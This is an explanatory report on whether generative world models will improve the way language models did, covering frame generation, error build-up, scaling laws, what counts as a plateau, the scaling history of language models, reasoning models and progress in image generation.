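# Will Generative World Models Progress as Language Models Did?

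## What is a generative world model, and what would a plateau look like?

A generative world model is an AI system that produces an environment one frame at a time, usually as video, and responds to what a user does inside it. When the user presses a key to turn left, for example, the model draws what lies to the left. It relies on what it learned from recordings about how such places look and react, rather than on a designer's layout or a game engine. Genie 3, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced for Google DeepMind, makes such environments from a written prompt. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) foresee uses that include crisis planning, engineering tests and robot training.

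People who ask how fast world models will improve often compare them with language models, the technology behind chatbots. By a common account, language models improved as developers made them bigger, then progress slowed until a new idea sped it up again. Whether world models will follow the same course depends partly on what counts as a "plateau", a word people use for several different things.

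Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, the term can mean little more than a learned function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and its reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this narrow sense with much broader ones. Some systems predict only an internal summary of what comes next, without drawing it, while a generative world model outputs the observations themselves. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) expresses such a model as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history so far, the action just taken and any extra instruction, such as a line of text.

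A world model, unlike a video generator, responds to actions while it runs. A video generator takes its prompt once and commonly works on all the frames of a clip together, so the tenth frame can depend on the fiftieth. A world model cannot work that way, because the fiftieth frame depends on keys that nobody has pressed yet. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, where they turned an image generator into GameNGen, a playable imitation of the shooter DOOM. They warn that interactive simulation is "more than just very fast video generation". A language model is closer in structure to a world model, since it also produces its output piece by piece, based on what it has already produced, but it predicts how a text continues rather than how an environment changes when someone acts on it.

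### How a world model makes a frame

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model trained on 10,000 hours of Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football. The model generates all four players' views in real time, at 20 frames a second.

An encoder first compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, about 192 times fewer values than the raw pixels. This saves time and makes prediction easier. Hu and colleagues built two versions that worked on pixels directly and gave them the same total number of training steps. They scored the versions on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated frames with those of real ones. Lower scores are better. The compressed version scored 10.7, and the pixel versions scored 81 and 105.

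The network then receives a window of 20 compressed frames, or two seconds of play, and the keys each player is pressing. The newest frame in the window starts as random noise. The network was trained on real frames mixed with noise and learned the direction from the noise back to the frame, so it can now move the noise, in a few steps, toward a frame that fits the earlier frames and the keys. Most recent world models use this method, called diffusion. The main alternative turns each frame into a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts them one at a time, as a language model does with text.

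A decoder turns the result back into pictures. In the Rocket League model, the whole step takes about 70 milliseconds and yields two video frames. The new compressed frame joins the window, the oldest drops out, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

A two-second window can leave out information the model needs to generate later frames. Every environment has a hidden state, meaning facts that are not visible in the current frame but affect later ones, such as a monster behind a closed door. Once the last frame showing the monster drops out of the window, the input contains no record of it. GameNGen had little more than three seconds of history, yet much of the game's state lasted far longer. Some of that state, such as health and ammunition, is shown on the screen, so each new frame carries it forward.

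### Why errors build up

In the simplest form of training, called teacher forcing, the network predicts the next frame from real earlier frames. In use, it predicts from frames it generated itself. A slight blur in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, and the network was never trained on blurred frames. Valevski and colleagues show a rollout in which the picture degrades severely after 20 to 30 frames, even though the player stands still.

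Their remedy was to add noise to the history frames during training and tell the network how much, so that it learned to correct flawed input. With this change, people compared three-second clips of the generated game, taken after five to ten minutes of play, with clips of the real game. They picked the real one only half the time, as they would by guessing. Hu and colleagues give every frame in a training clip its own random amount of noise. With the same batch size and training schedule, this cut the FID four seconds into a rollout to 10.7, from 32.5 with teacher forcing. Over five minutes, the teacher-forced model's score stayed about ten times worse.

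According to *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), better data or longer training will not close the gap between real and self-made history, and the training procedure has to change. If that is right, scale cannot fix some faults of world models. One family of methods changes the procedure by training a model on its own rollouts. *LIVE* (2026) notes that this slows the build-up of errors, but that quality still drops beyond the rollout length used in training. The Rocket League model, however, held steady for five minutes after training on clips of a few seconds. Its game had three fixed arenas, and a single bot drove every car.

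A world model's output can also look stable while being inaccurate. GameNGen's rollouts often diverged from the real game within a few steps, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up, but they still looked like DOOM.

### Scaling laws and shrinking gains

Developers track training with the prediction loss, the average error on held-out data in whatever quantity the model learns to predict. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the size of the effort:

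L(x) = L0 + A x^(-a)

Here L is the loss, and x is training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations), model size or data. L0 is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as x grows without limit. A x^(-a) is the reducible loss, which scaling can still remove. A is the reducible loss when x equals 1, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as x grows. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that curves of this form fit the losses of models of images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems.

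Suppose, with invented numbers, that L0 is 2, A is 1 and a is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly halves the reducible loss.

| Compute | Loss | Reducible loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 2.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Going from 1 to 10 takes nine extra units of compute and lowers the loss by half a point. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 extra units and lowers it by about a sixteenth of a point. A plot of loss against compute therefore flattens, even though the same law holds in every row. A real fault would show up as a departure from the curve, such as a loss of 2.20 at 1,000 units, where the law gives 2.125. Measured exponents also tend to be smaller than 0.3. For video, Henighan and colleagues fitted 0.14, at which ten times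 the compute removes a little over a quarter of the reducible loss.

A fixed amount of training compute has to be split between a bigger model and more data, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow roughly 3.2 times, whereas earlier advice was to grow the model 5.5 times and the data 1.8 times. The 2022 result works out to about 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

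Some loss is irreducible because the past does not fully determine the future. An opponent in a match may or may not jump at a given moment, and even a perfect model could only give each possibility its correct probability. For models that predict tokens, Henighan and colleagues interpret the irreducible loss, L0, as an estimate of the data's entropy, or built-in unpredictability, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Diffusion models also have an irreducible loss, but it is a different quantity because their loss is an average squared error.

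L0 is hard to measure because nobody trains a model of unlimited size. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted scaling laws across roughly a tenfold range of compute and found that a high L0 with a steep slope matches the points about as well as a low L0 with a gentle slope. The first fit implies that the gains from scaling are nearly exhausted, and the second that large gains remain.

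### Three things people call a plateau

A plateau in the loss may mean that it is nearing its irreducible level. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters came close to that level on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. There may still be useful things to learn after the loss flattens. When the researchers retrained their image generators to classify photographs, accuracy kept improving with model size after the generative loss had levelled off. The same could be true of a world model, where a ball that bounces the wrong way may affect only a few pixels and so add little to the loss.

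Scores on a benchmark, or standard test, may flatten because they have little room left to rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level observed. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation. They use "stagnation" for scores that bunch together below the ceiling, which a later advance in training or design can end. One measure can also flatten while another keeps improving, as happened in the Rocket League experiments. Hu and colleagues held compute fixed and varied only the amount of distinct footage. Above roughly 50 hours, the FID stopped improving, but a measure of how faithfully the video followed the players' key presses kept rising. Someone looking only at the FID would have concluded that more data had stopped helping.

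Users may also see no improvement from one release to the next, but their impressions reflect their own changing standards as well as the product. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and can reject both as bad. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Across the whole site, users rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%), although a typical model from the later month would have been expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month.

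Since these conditions can occur separately, a claim about a plateau means little without a specified measure. A workable definition of a plateau is a period in which more data and compute, used in the same way, produce little improvement on that measure.

### New methods and scaling

The phrase "used in the same way" distinguishes scaling from new methods. Scaling means moving along a curve by increasing x while the recipe stays fixed. A new method changes the curve by lowering A or L0, or by raising a.

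In the invented example, a method that halved A would lower the loss at 100 units of compute from 2.25 to 2.125. The old method needs 1,000 units to reach that loss, so the new one has a compute multiplier of ten. Lowering L0 usually requires giving the model new information. For example, a Rocket League model that receives only one player's key presses has to guess what the other three players will do, however large it is. It would not have to guess if it received all four players' key presses.

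Some cases are harder to classify. Hoffmann and colleagues used an existing kind of network but divided the same compute differently between model size and training data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher, which was four times its size and trained with the same compute. This better division counts here as a method because it produces a new curve on a plot of loss against compute.

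In the account of language models that people now apply to world models, developers moved along one curve until the gains became small, and then a new method gave them a better curve. The open questions for world models are how far along their present curve they are, how much of their progress so far came from moving along a curve and how much from changing curves, and whether the next reported slowdown will be in the loss, in benchmark scores or in users' impressions.

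## Did language models plateau, and what ended the slowdowns?

In one broad index of language-model ability, the only flat stretch runs from March 2023 to February 2024. Talk of a plateau is mostly about pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In late 2024, well after the flat stretch, several newsrooms reported that bigger pretraining runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. Models that reason at length before answering then took over, and scores rose quickly, but the flat stretch had ended before the first of these models appeared.

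### Early previews and the first scaling law

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were previews more than products, and most of the improvement between them came from making the model bigger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before becoming incoherent. If someone typed "TL;DR:" after an article, it attempted a summary, usually a poor one, although nobody had trained it to summarize. GPT-3 had nearly the same design but 175 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it added two-digit numbers without error in OpenAI's tests and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. A 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit arithmetic right only about half the time.

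A few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that prediction loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute, as long as the other inputs do not limit it. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05, in a formula that set no minimum loss, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Developers therefore expected diminishing returns from the start, but bet that small drops in loss would keep bringing new abilities, as they had with arithmetic.

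### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models, without much more data, and developers largely did. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, DeepMind's Gopher on about one, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, on about half a token.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training large models for too few steps had wasted compute. Chinchilla, their smaller model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That was more than seven points above Gopher, and Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which was over seven times its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the earlier advice to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from the early part of training, before the models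 converged, which biased their conclusions toward large models trained for fewer steps.

The largest language models were still setting records when Chinchilla appeared, so it did not end a plateau. By measuring the scaling curve again, Hoffmann and colleagues found a better way to use the same compute budget. If developers had kept adding parameters without adding training text, they would probably have caused a slowdown and might well have blamed it on scaling itself.

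### The reports of late 2024, and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had not released a much larger successor by the autumn of 2024. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, called Orion internally, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was no more reliable than GPT-4 at coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

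OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company described it as its largest model yet and charged developers 30 times as much for input text as for GPT-4o, its standard model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, two points above the 135.6 that the trend for models without built-in reasoning predicted for its release date. This comparison is slightly circular, since GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models Epoch used to fit the trend, but the index gives no evidence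 that this very large pretraining run fell below it. GPT-4.5 did score lower than OpenAI's own reasoning model o1, which had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss curve, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the loss followed its scaling law. The reported disappointment was about what the model could do for the money, and a model can disappoint in that way even if its loss falls exactly as predicted.

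### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The method behind o1 trains a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the model writes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. The program compares each final answer with the known one (for code, it runs tests) and scores the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable. In a slightly simplified version of the procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, each attempt is weighted by the distance between its score and the average, which is 0.75 for a success and 0.25 for a failure. The model doesn't need written solutions to imitate, and computers can check millions of answers.

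Length matters because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it must answer immediately, it does about as much work on a hard problem as on an easy one. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each step in the next, and the total computation grows with the number of tokens it writes. Training on problems with checkable answers encourages longer working even if no one asks for it, because attempts that go back and catch a mistake succeed more often. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a version of its R1 models this way, without human-written solutions. The model's answers grew longer during training, and its score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

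OpenAI had shown a similar jump in September 2024, when it previewed o1, which scored 74% on the same exam, against 12% for GPT-4o. Two plots in the announcement showed accuracy rising steadily with each multiplication of the compute spent on reinforcement learning or of the compute the model spent on a question. Developers had been increasing pretraining compute, and now they had two more kinds of compute to increase.

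Both new forms of scaling started small. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A company can increase spending of that size tenfold before it starts to rival the cost of pretraining. Further increases on that scale are harder, so some forecasters expected the faster pace to ease in 2026 or 2027.

R1 also makes the new method's effect unusually easy to isolate, because DeepSeek built it on the same pretrained network as an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's data, V3, from late December 2024, scores 133.1 (90% interval 128.6 to 135.6), and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8). This gain, none of which came from pretraining, is about as large as a year's progress at the old rate.

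The results of reinforcement learning still depended on the pretrained model. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a smaller, 32-billion-parameter pretrained model, it scored 47% on the AIME, well short of the larger model's 71%. Reinforcement learning makes a model's correct attempts more likely, and a weaker model produces fewer correct attempts to learn from.

### Did overall progress slow?

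The table lists some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's index. The October 2024 Claude and GPT-4.5 set records only among models without built-in reasoning.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
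| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without built-in reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models from September 2024 on. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. By this measure, the pace more than doubled around the time newspapers were reporting a slowdown.

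Progress was uneven around the average of 6. The record rose by 0.3 points over the eleven months from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, which is as close to a plateau as anything in the data. Over the next twelve months, to GPT-4.5, models without built-in reasoning gained 11 points. The recovery was therefore well under way before o1, at a pace not much slower than the later one. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also dated the speed-up to before o1, placing it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed the model. It estimated gains of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after.

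The flat year is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, so its score may be too high, in which case the record was rising all along. The size of a point on the index is also arbitrary. A different statistical model would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so any claim that progress doubled depends on the model used.

Epoch therefore compared four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Progress sped up on three of them: Epoch's own index, a mathematics index, and a measure of task length from the evaluation group METR. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump on all three, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, based on an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no change in pace. WeirdML gives models only five tries and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has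 not targeted that setting. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the comparison could have missed a real change.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures models in a unit that people understand, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed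 results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Progress sped up without any very large jumps, but less than he had thought possible. He had considered a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 plausible, given so much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

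After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements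 above 16 hours were unreliable.

A tenfold increase in human time may also add more difficulty at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In METR's original data, GPT-4's time horizon was about 5 minutes and o1's was about 40, so much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

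### The record to late 2026

Reports of a slowdown returned in September 2025, when Criddle, Murphy and Bradshaw (2025) wrote in the Financial Times article *Big AI firms pump money into world models as LLM advances slow* that the leaps between language models had been shrinking. GPT-5 was indeed only 2.5 points above the previous record-holder, o3-pro, but o3-pro was just two months old. In the eleven months up to GPT-5, the record had risen by more than 13 points in five steps. When developers release models more often, each step is smaller even if the overall pace of progress stays the same.

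Mathematics scores show how much models improved afterwards. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as 李 reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the revisions do not account for a difference of that size. Tier 4 can now measure little further progress.

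These two scores mark only the start and end of the interval, so they cannot rule out a pause in between. Epoch's index covers more of the interval. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, reaches 165.3 at the start of September, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared.

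Progress has been less impressive where a program cannot check the answer. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

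Extrapolating METR's trend with Epoch's index gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is 133 times what OpenAI found in its own internal work and 177 times what Google found, which would put the horizons on that work at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness. Still, a gap that wide means that rapid progress on a benchmark of tidy tasks is poor evidence of progress on untidy ones.

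### Did pretraining start to pay again?

Developers credit their recent models partly to better pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, cited improvements in both pretraining and post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) and rejected the idea that scaling was over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Both companies have an interest in making such claims, and neither released a comparison of an older and a newer pretrained network given the same post-training, which would settle whether better pretraining helped.

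Some outside evidence comes from models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, scored 140.6 on Epoch AI's index, three points above GPT-4.5, which was released five months earlier and cost far more to run. Direct answers had therefore kept improving, but this is weak evidence that larger pretraining runs were the reason. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning on K2, and better training text could explain much of the gain. The public record shows at most that pretraining kept contributing. Measuring how much it contributed would require different data.

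### A rescue, or several inputs growing together?

The case that built-in reasoning rescued language models from a slowdown is stronger than it looks from the smooth curves. If models without it had kept improving at the 6 points a year of Epoch's trend line, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144. At 2024's rate of 11 points a year, it would have been about 151. The actual record was 162.5. DeepSeek's pair of models shows that adding reasoning to an unchanged pretrained network produced a large gain. OpenAI, which had spent more than anyone on the old approach, stopped releasing models that relied on it alone.

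OpenAI previewed o1 two months before the reports of November 2024 made the slowdown widely known, which makes it difficult to say that reasoning models ended it. o1 also combined existing techniques. Researchers had been prompting language models to write out their steps since 2022, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow instructions in the same year. In 2024, pretrained models had become good enough for the combination to work, and companies began to spend heavily on it. Epoch warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, because reinforcement learning, longer answers and more compute per answer all grew within the same few months.

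Pretraining alone probably became a worse use of money around 2024, though nobody outside the companies has seen a loss curve flatten. Overall progress did not stall then on any of these measures. Developers moved money to whichever input was cheapest to improve, and they began doing so before the previous input was exhausted.

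## Did image, audio and video generation follow the same course?

Image generators improved little in 2024, soon after the plateau in language models. Human judges only slightly preferred the best image model of December 2024 to the best of December 2023. Image models joined to language models then did much better. Speech models that learn from recordings alone improve so slowly with compute that many researchers now start from a text model instead. Progress in video is harder to judge, because developers changed several things at once and OpenAI closed its best-known video product in 2026 to free computing power for other work.

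### Images

OpenAI's DALL-E gave an early preview of image generation in January 2021. It was a 12-billion-parameter network of the same kind as GPT-3, and it generated a picture as a continuation of its caption, using 1,024 tokens, each representing a small square of the image. DALL-E could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but OpenAI never gave the public access to it.

Image generators came into wide use in about 20 months. In December 2021 Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion, which applies diffusion to a compressed picture. Most world models now do the same with video frames. Stable Diffusion, released to the public in August 2022, used compressed pictures with 1/48 as many numbers as the originals, so people could run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. A month later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. By November 2026 people were making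 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

The best record of progress since then comes from human votes. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, shows people two pictures made from the same prompt and asks which reflects the prompt better. The company converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons. The table gives some of the record-holders in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* as it stood in late September 2026. The ratings have margins of error of 8 to 11 points.

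| Released | Model | Rating | Expected wins over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 542 | |
| September 2023 | DALL-E 3 | 776 | 79% |
| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 64% |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (v002) | 915 | 56% |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | 1010 | 63% |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 | 63% |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | 1171 | 59% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 53% |

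The record rose by 332 points in the 15 months to December 2023 and by 41 in the next 12. Midjourney's own models went longer without much improvement. Version 6.1, from July 2024, rates below version 6, and an early version 7, from April 2025, rates only four points above it.

Many developers adopted new methods that year, including transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and a variant of diffusion called flow matching. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used both in the model it announced in February 2024, which scored 161 points higher than its July 2023 model. But Stability AI was catching up with Midjourney, so its large gain did not raise the field's best score.

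The record rating jumped when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025. A month later, OpenAI offered the generator to other developers as GPT Image 1, which rates 95 points above the best model of 2024. OpenAI described it as producing a picture piece by piece. The first DALL-E also worked that way, but GPT Image 1 had a far more capable language model attached. Google followed with Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro in November. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that Google based the Pro version on its Gemini 3 Pro model. The Pro version rates 114 points above the model it replaced.

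### Why image models learned to spell and follow instructions

Early diffusion models received the prompt through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder had learned only to match pictures with captions. It also received common words as single tokens, so its input did not show how "exit" is spelled. The training captions came from the web and rarely included the words on a sign or mentioned who was standing on the left, so the model had little chance to learn how such details in a prompt should change the picture.

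Image generators spelled words more accurately as they grew. In 2022 Google trained its Parti model in four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and only the largest produced properly legible words on a sign. Generators also followed instructions more closely when they were trained on better captions. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions of the training pictures, and taught the generator mostly from those. When people used DALL-E 3, a chatbot expanded their short requests into similarly detailed prompts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes relabelled data of this kind, along with post-training, as an increasingly important source of gains compared with larger models alone.

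Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Nano Banana Pro could handle text cleanly, which had been "a thorny problem for years". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* notes that Google has not disclosed the image model's architecture or training methods, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the language model.

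An experiment in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to isolating the language model's part. The researchers wrote 801 very difficult prompts whose results a program can check, such as a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. An image passes only if it meets every hard requirement. GPT Image 2.5 had a pass rate of 14.9%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote each prompt first, the same image model's pass rate rose to 33.0%.

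The gain was largest where the prompt left something to work out. On tasks like the dice, the pass rate rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, because a language model can choose 23 numbers with the right total and the image model then only has to draw them. On tasks involving text, it rose from 30.4% to 62.2%. One of these asks for 12 rhyming lines ending in "-ation", so many of the failures probably came from lacking the right words rather than from being unable to draw letters. On spatial tasks, the pass rate fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model made for rewriting prompts brought almost no overall improvement, which suggests that the quality of the language model matters.

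GPT-6 Astra did even better without an image generator, passing 40.5% of the time by writing a web page that drew the picture with code. However, a separate automatic judge rated its pictures less attractive. These results suggest that the restart of 2025 happened partly because image models gained from progress that developers had already made in text.

### Are human-preference ratings flattening?

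The image record rose by 190 points in 2025 and by 90 in the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 pace, about 120 points a year, is slower than that of 2025 but about three times that of 2024. Only the latest step, from GPT Image 2 to 2.5, looks small, and one step over five months is too little to establish a trend.

Elo ratings have no maximum, but they can still flatten while models improve if the prompts are too easy. When two pictures both do everything the prompt asks, judges choose by taste or at random, and the better model no longer wins more often. Scores on GenEval, an automatic test that mostly checks for a few objects and their colors and positions, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, leaving little room for improvement. On the GenOlympiad prompts, OpenAI's successive image models passed 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9% of the time, and the best image model, Nano Banana Pro,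 reached 23.9%. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that current models find difficult, which partly explains the low scores but not the steady rise.

The ratings also depend on who votes. Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1339 in an earlier snapshot from 2026 and at 1171 in September. A uniform shift wouldn't matter, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful, but the models' relative positions changed too. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, a newly added Chinese model, was level with GPT Image 1.5 in the earlier snapshot and 85 points behind it in the later one. Artificial Analysis may have changed its voters in between. For its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, at least, it now relies on a recruited panel and counts only those public votes cast before 2026.

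Arena, another voting site, shows different margins. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 led there by more than 240 points in April 2026, the largest lead in the site's history. On Artificial Analysis, it leads the best earlier model by 47 points. A 240-point lead means winning 80% of comparisons, and a 47-point lead means winning 57%. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain over the previous version, while Artificial Analysis shows a 45-point gain. Both sites show progress, but neither reliably measures its speed.

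Some of what voters reward has little to do with the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) presents several experiments that link attractive faces to higher preference, though none fully separates attractiveness from image quality. Developers can also train directly for preference. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers trained an existing open model, Ideogram 4, further in this way and raised its Arena rating to 19.5 points above that of the best public version, without new pretraining. That margin is nearly half of what the record gained on the other site in all of 2024.

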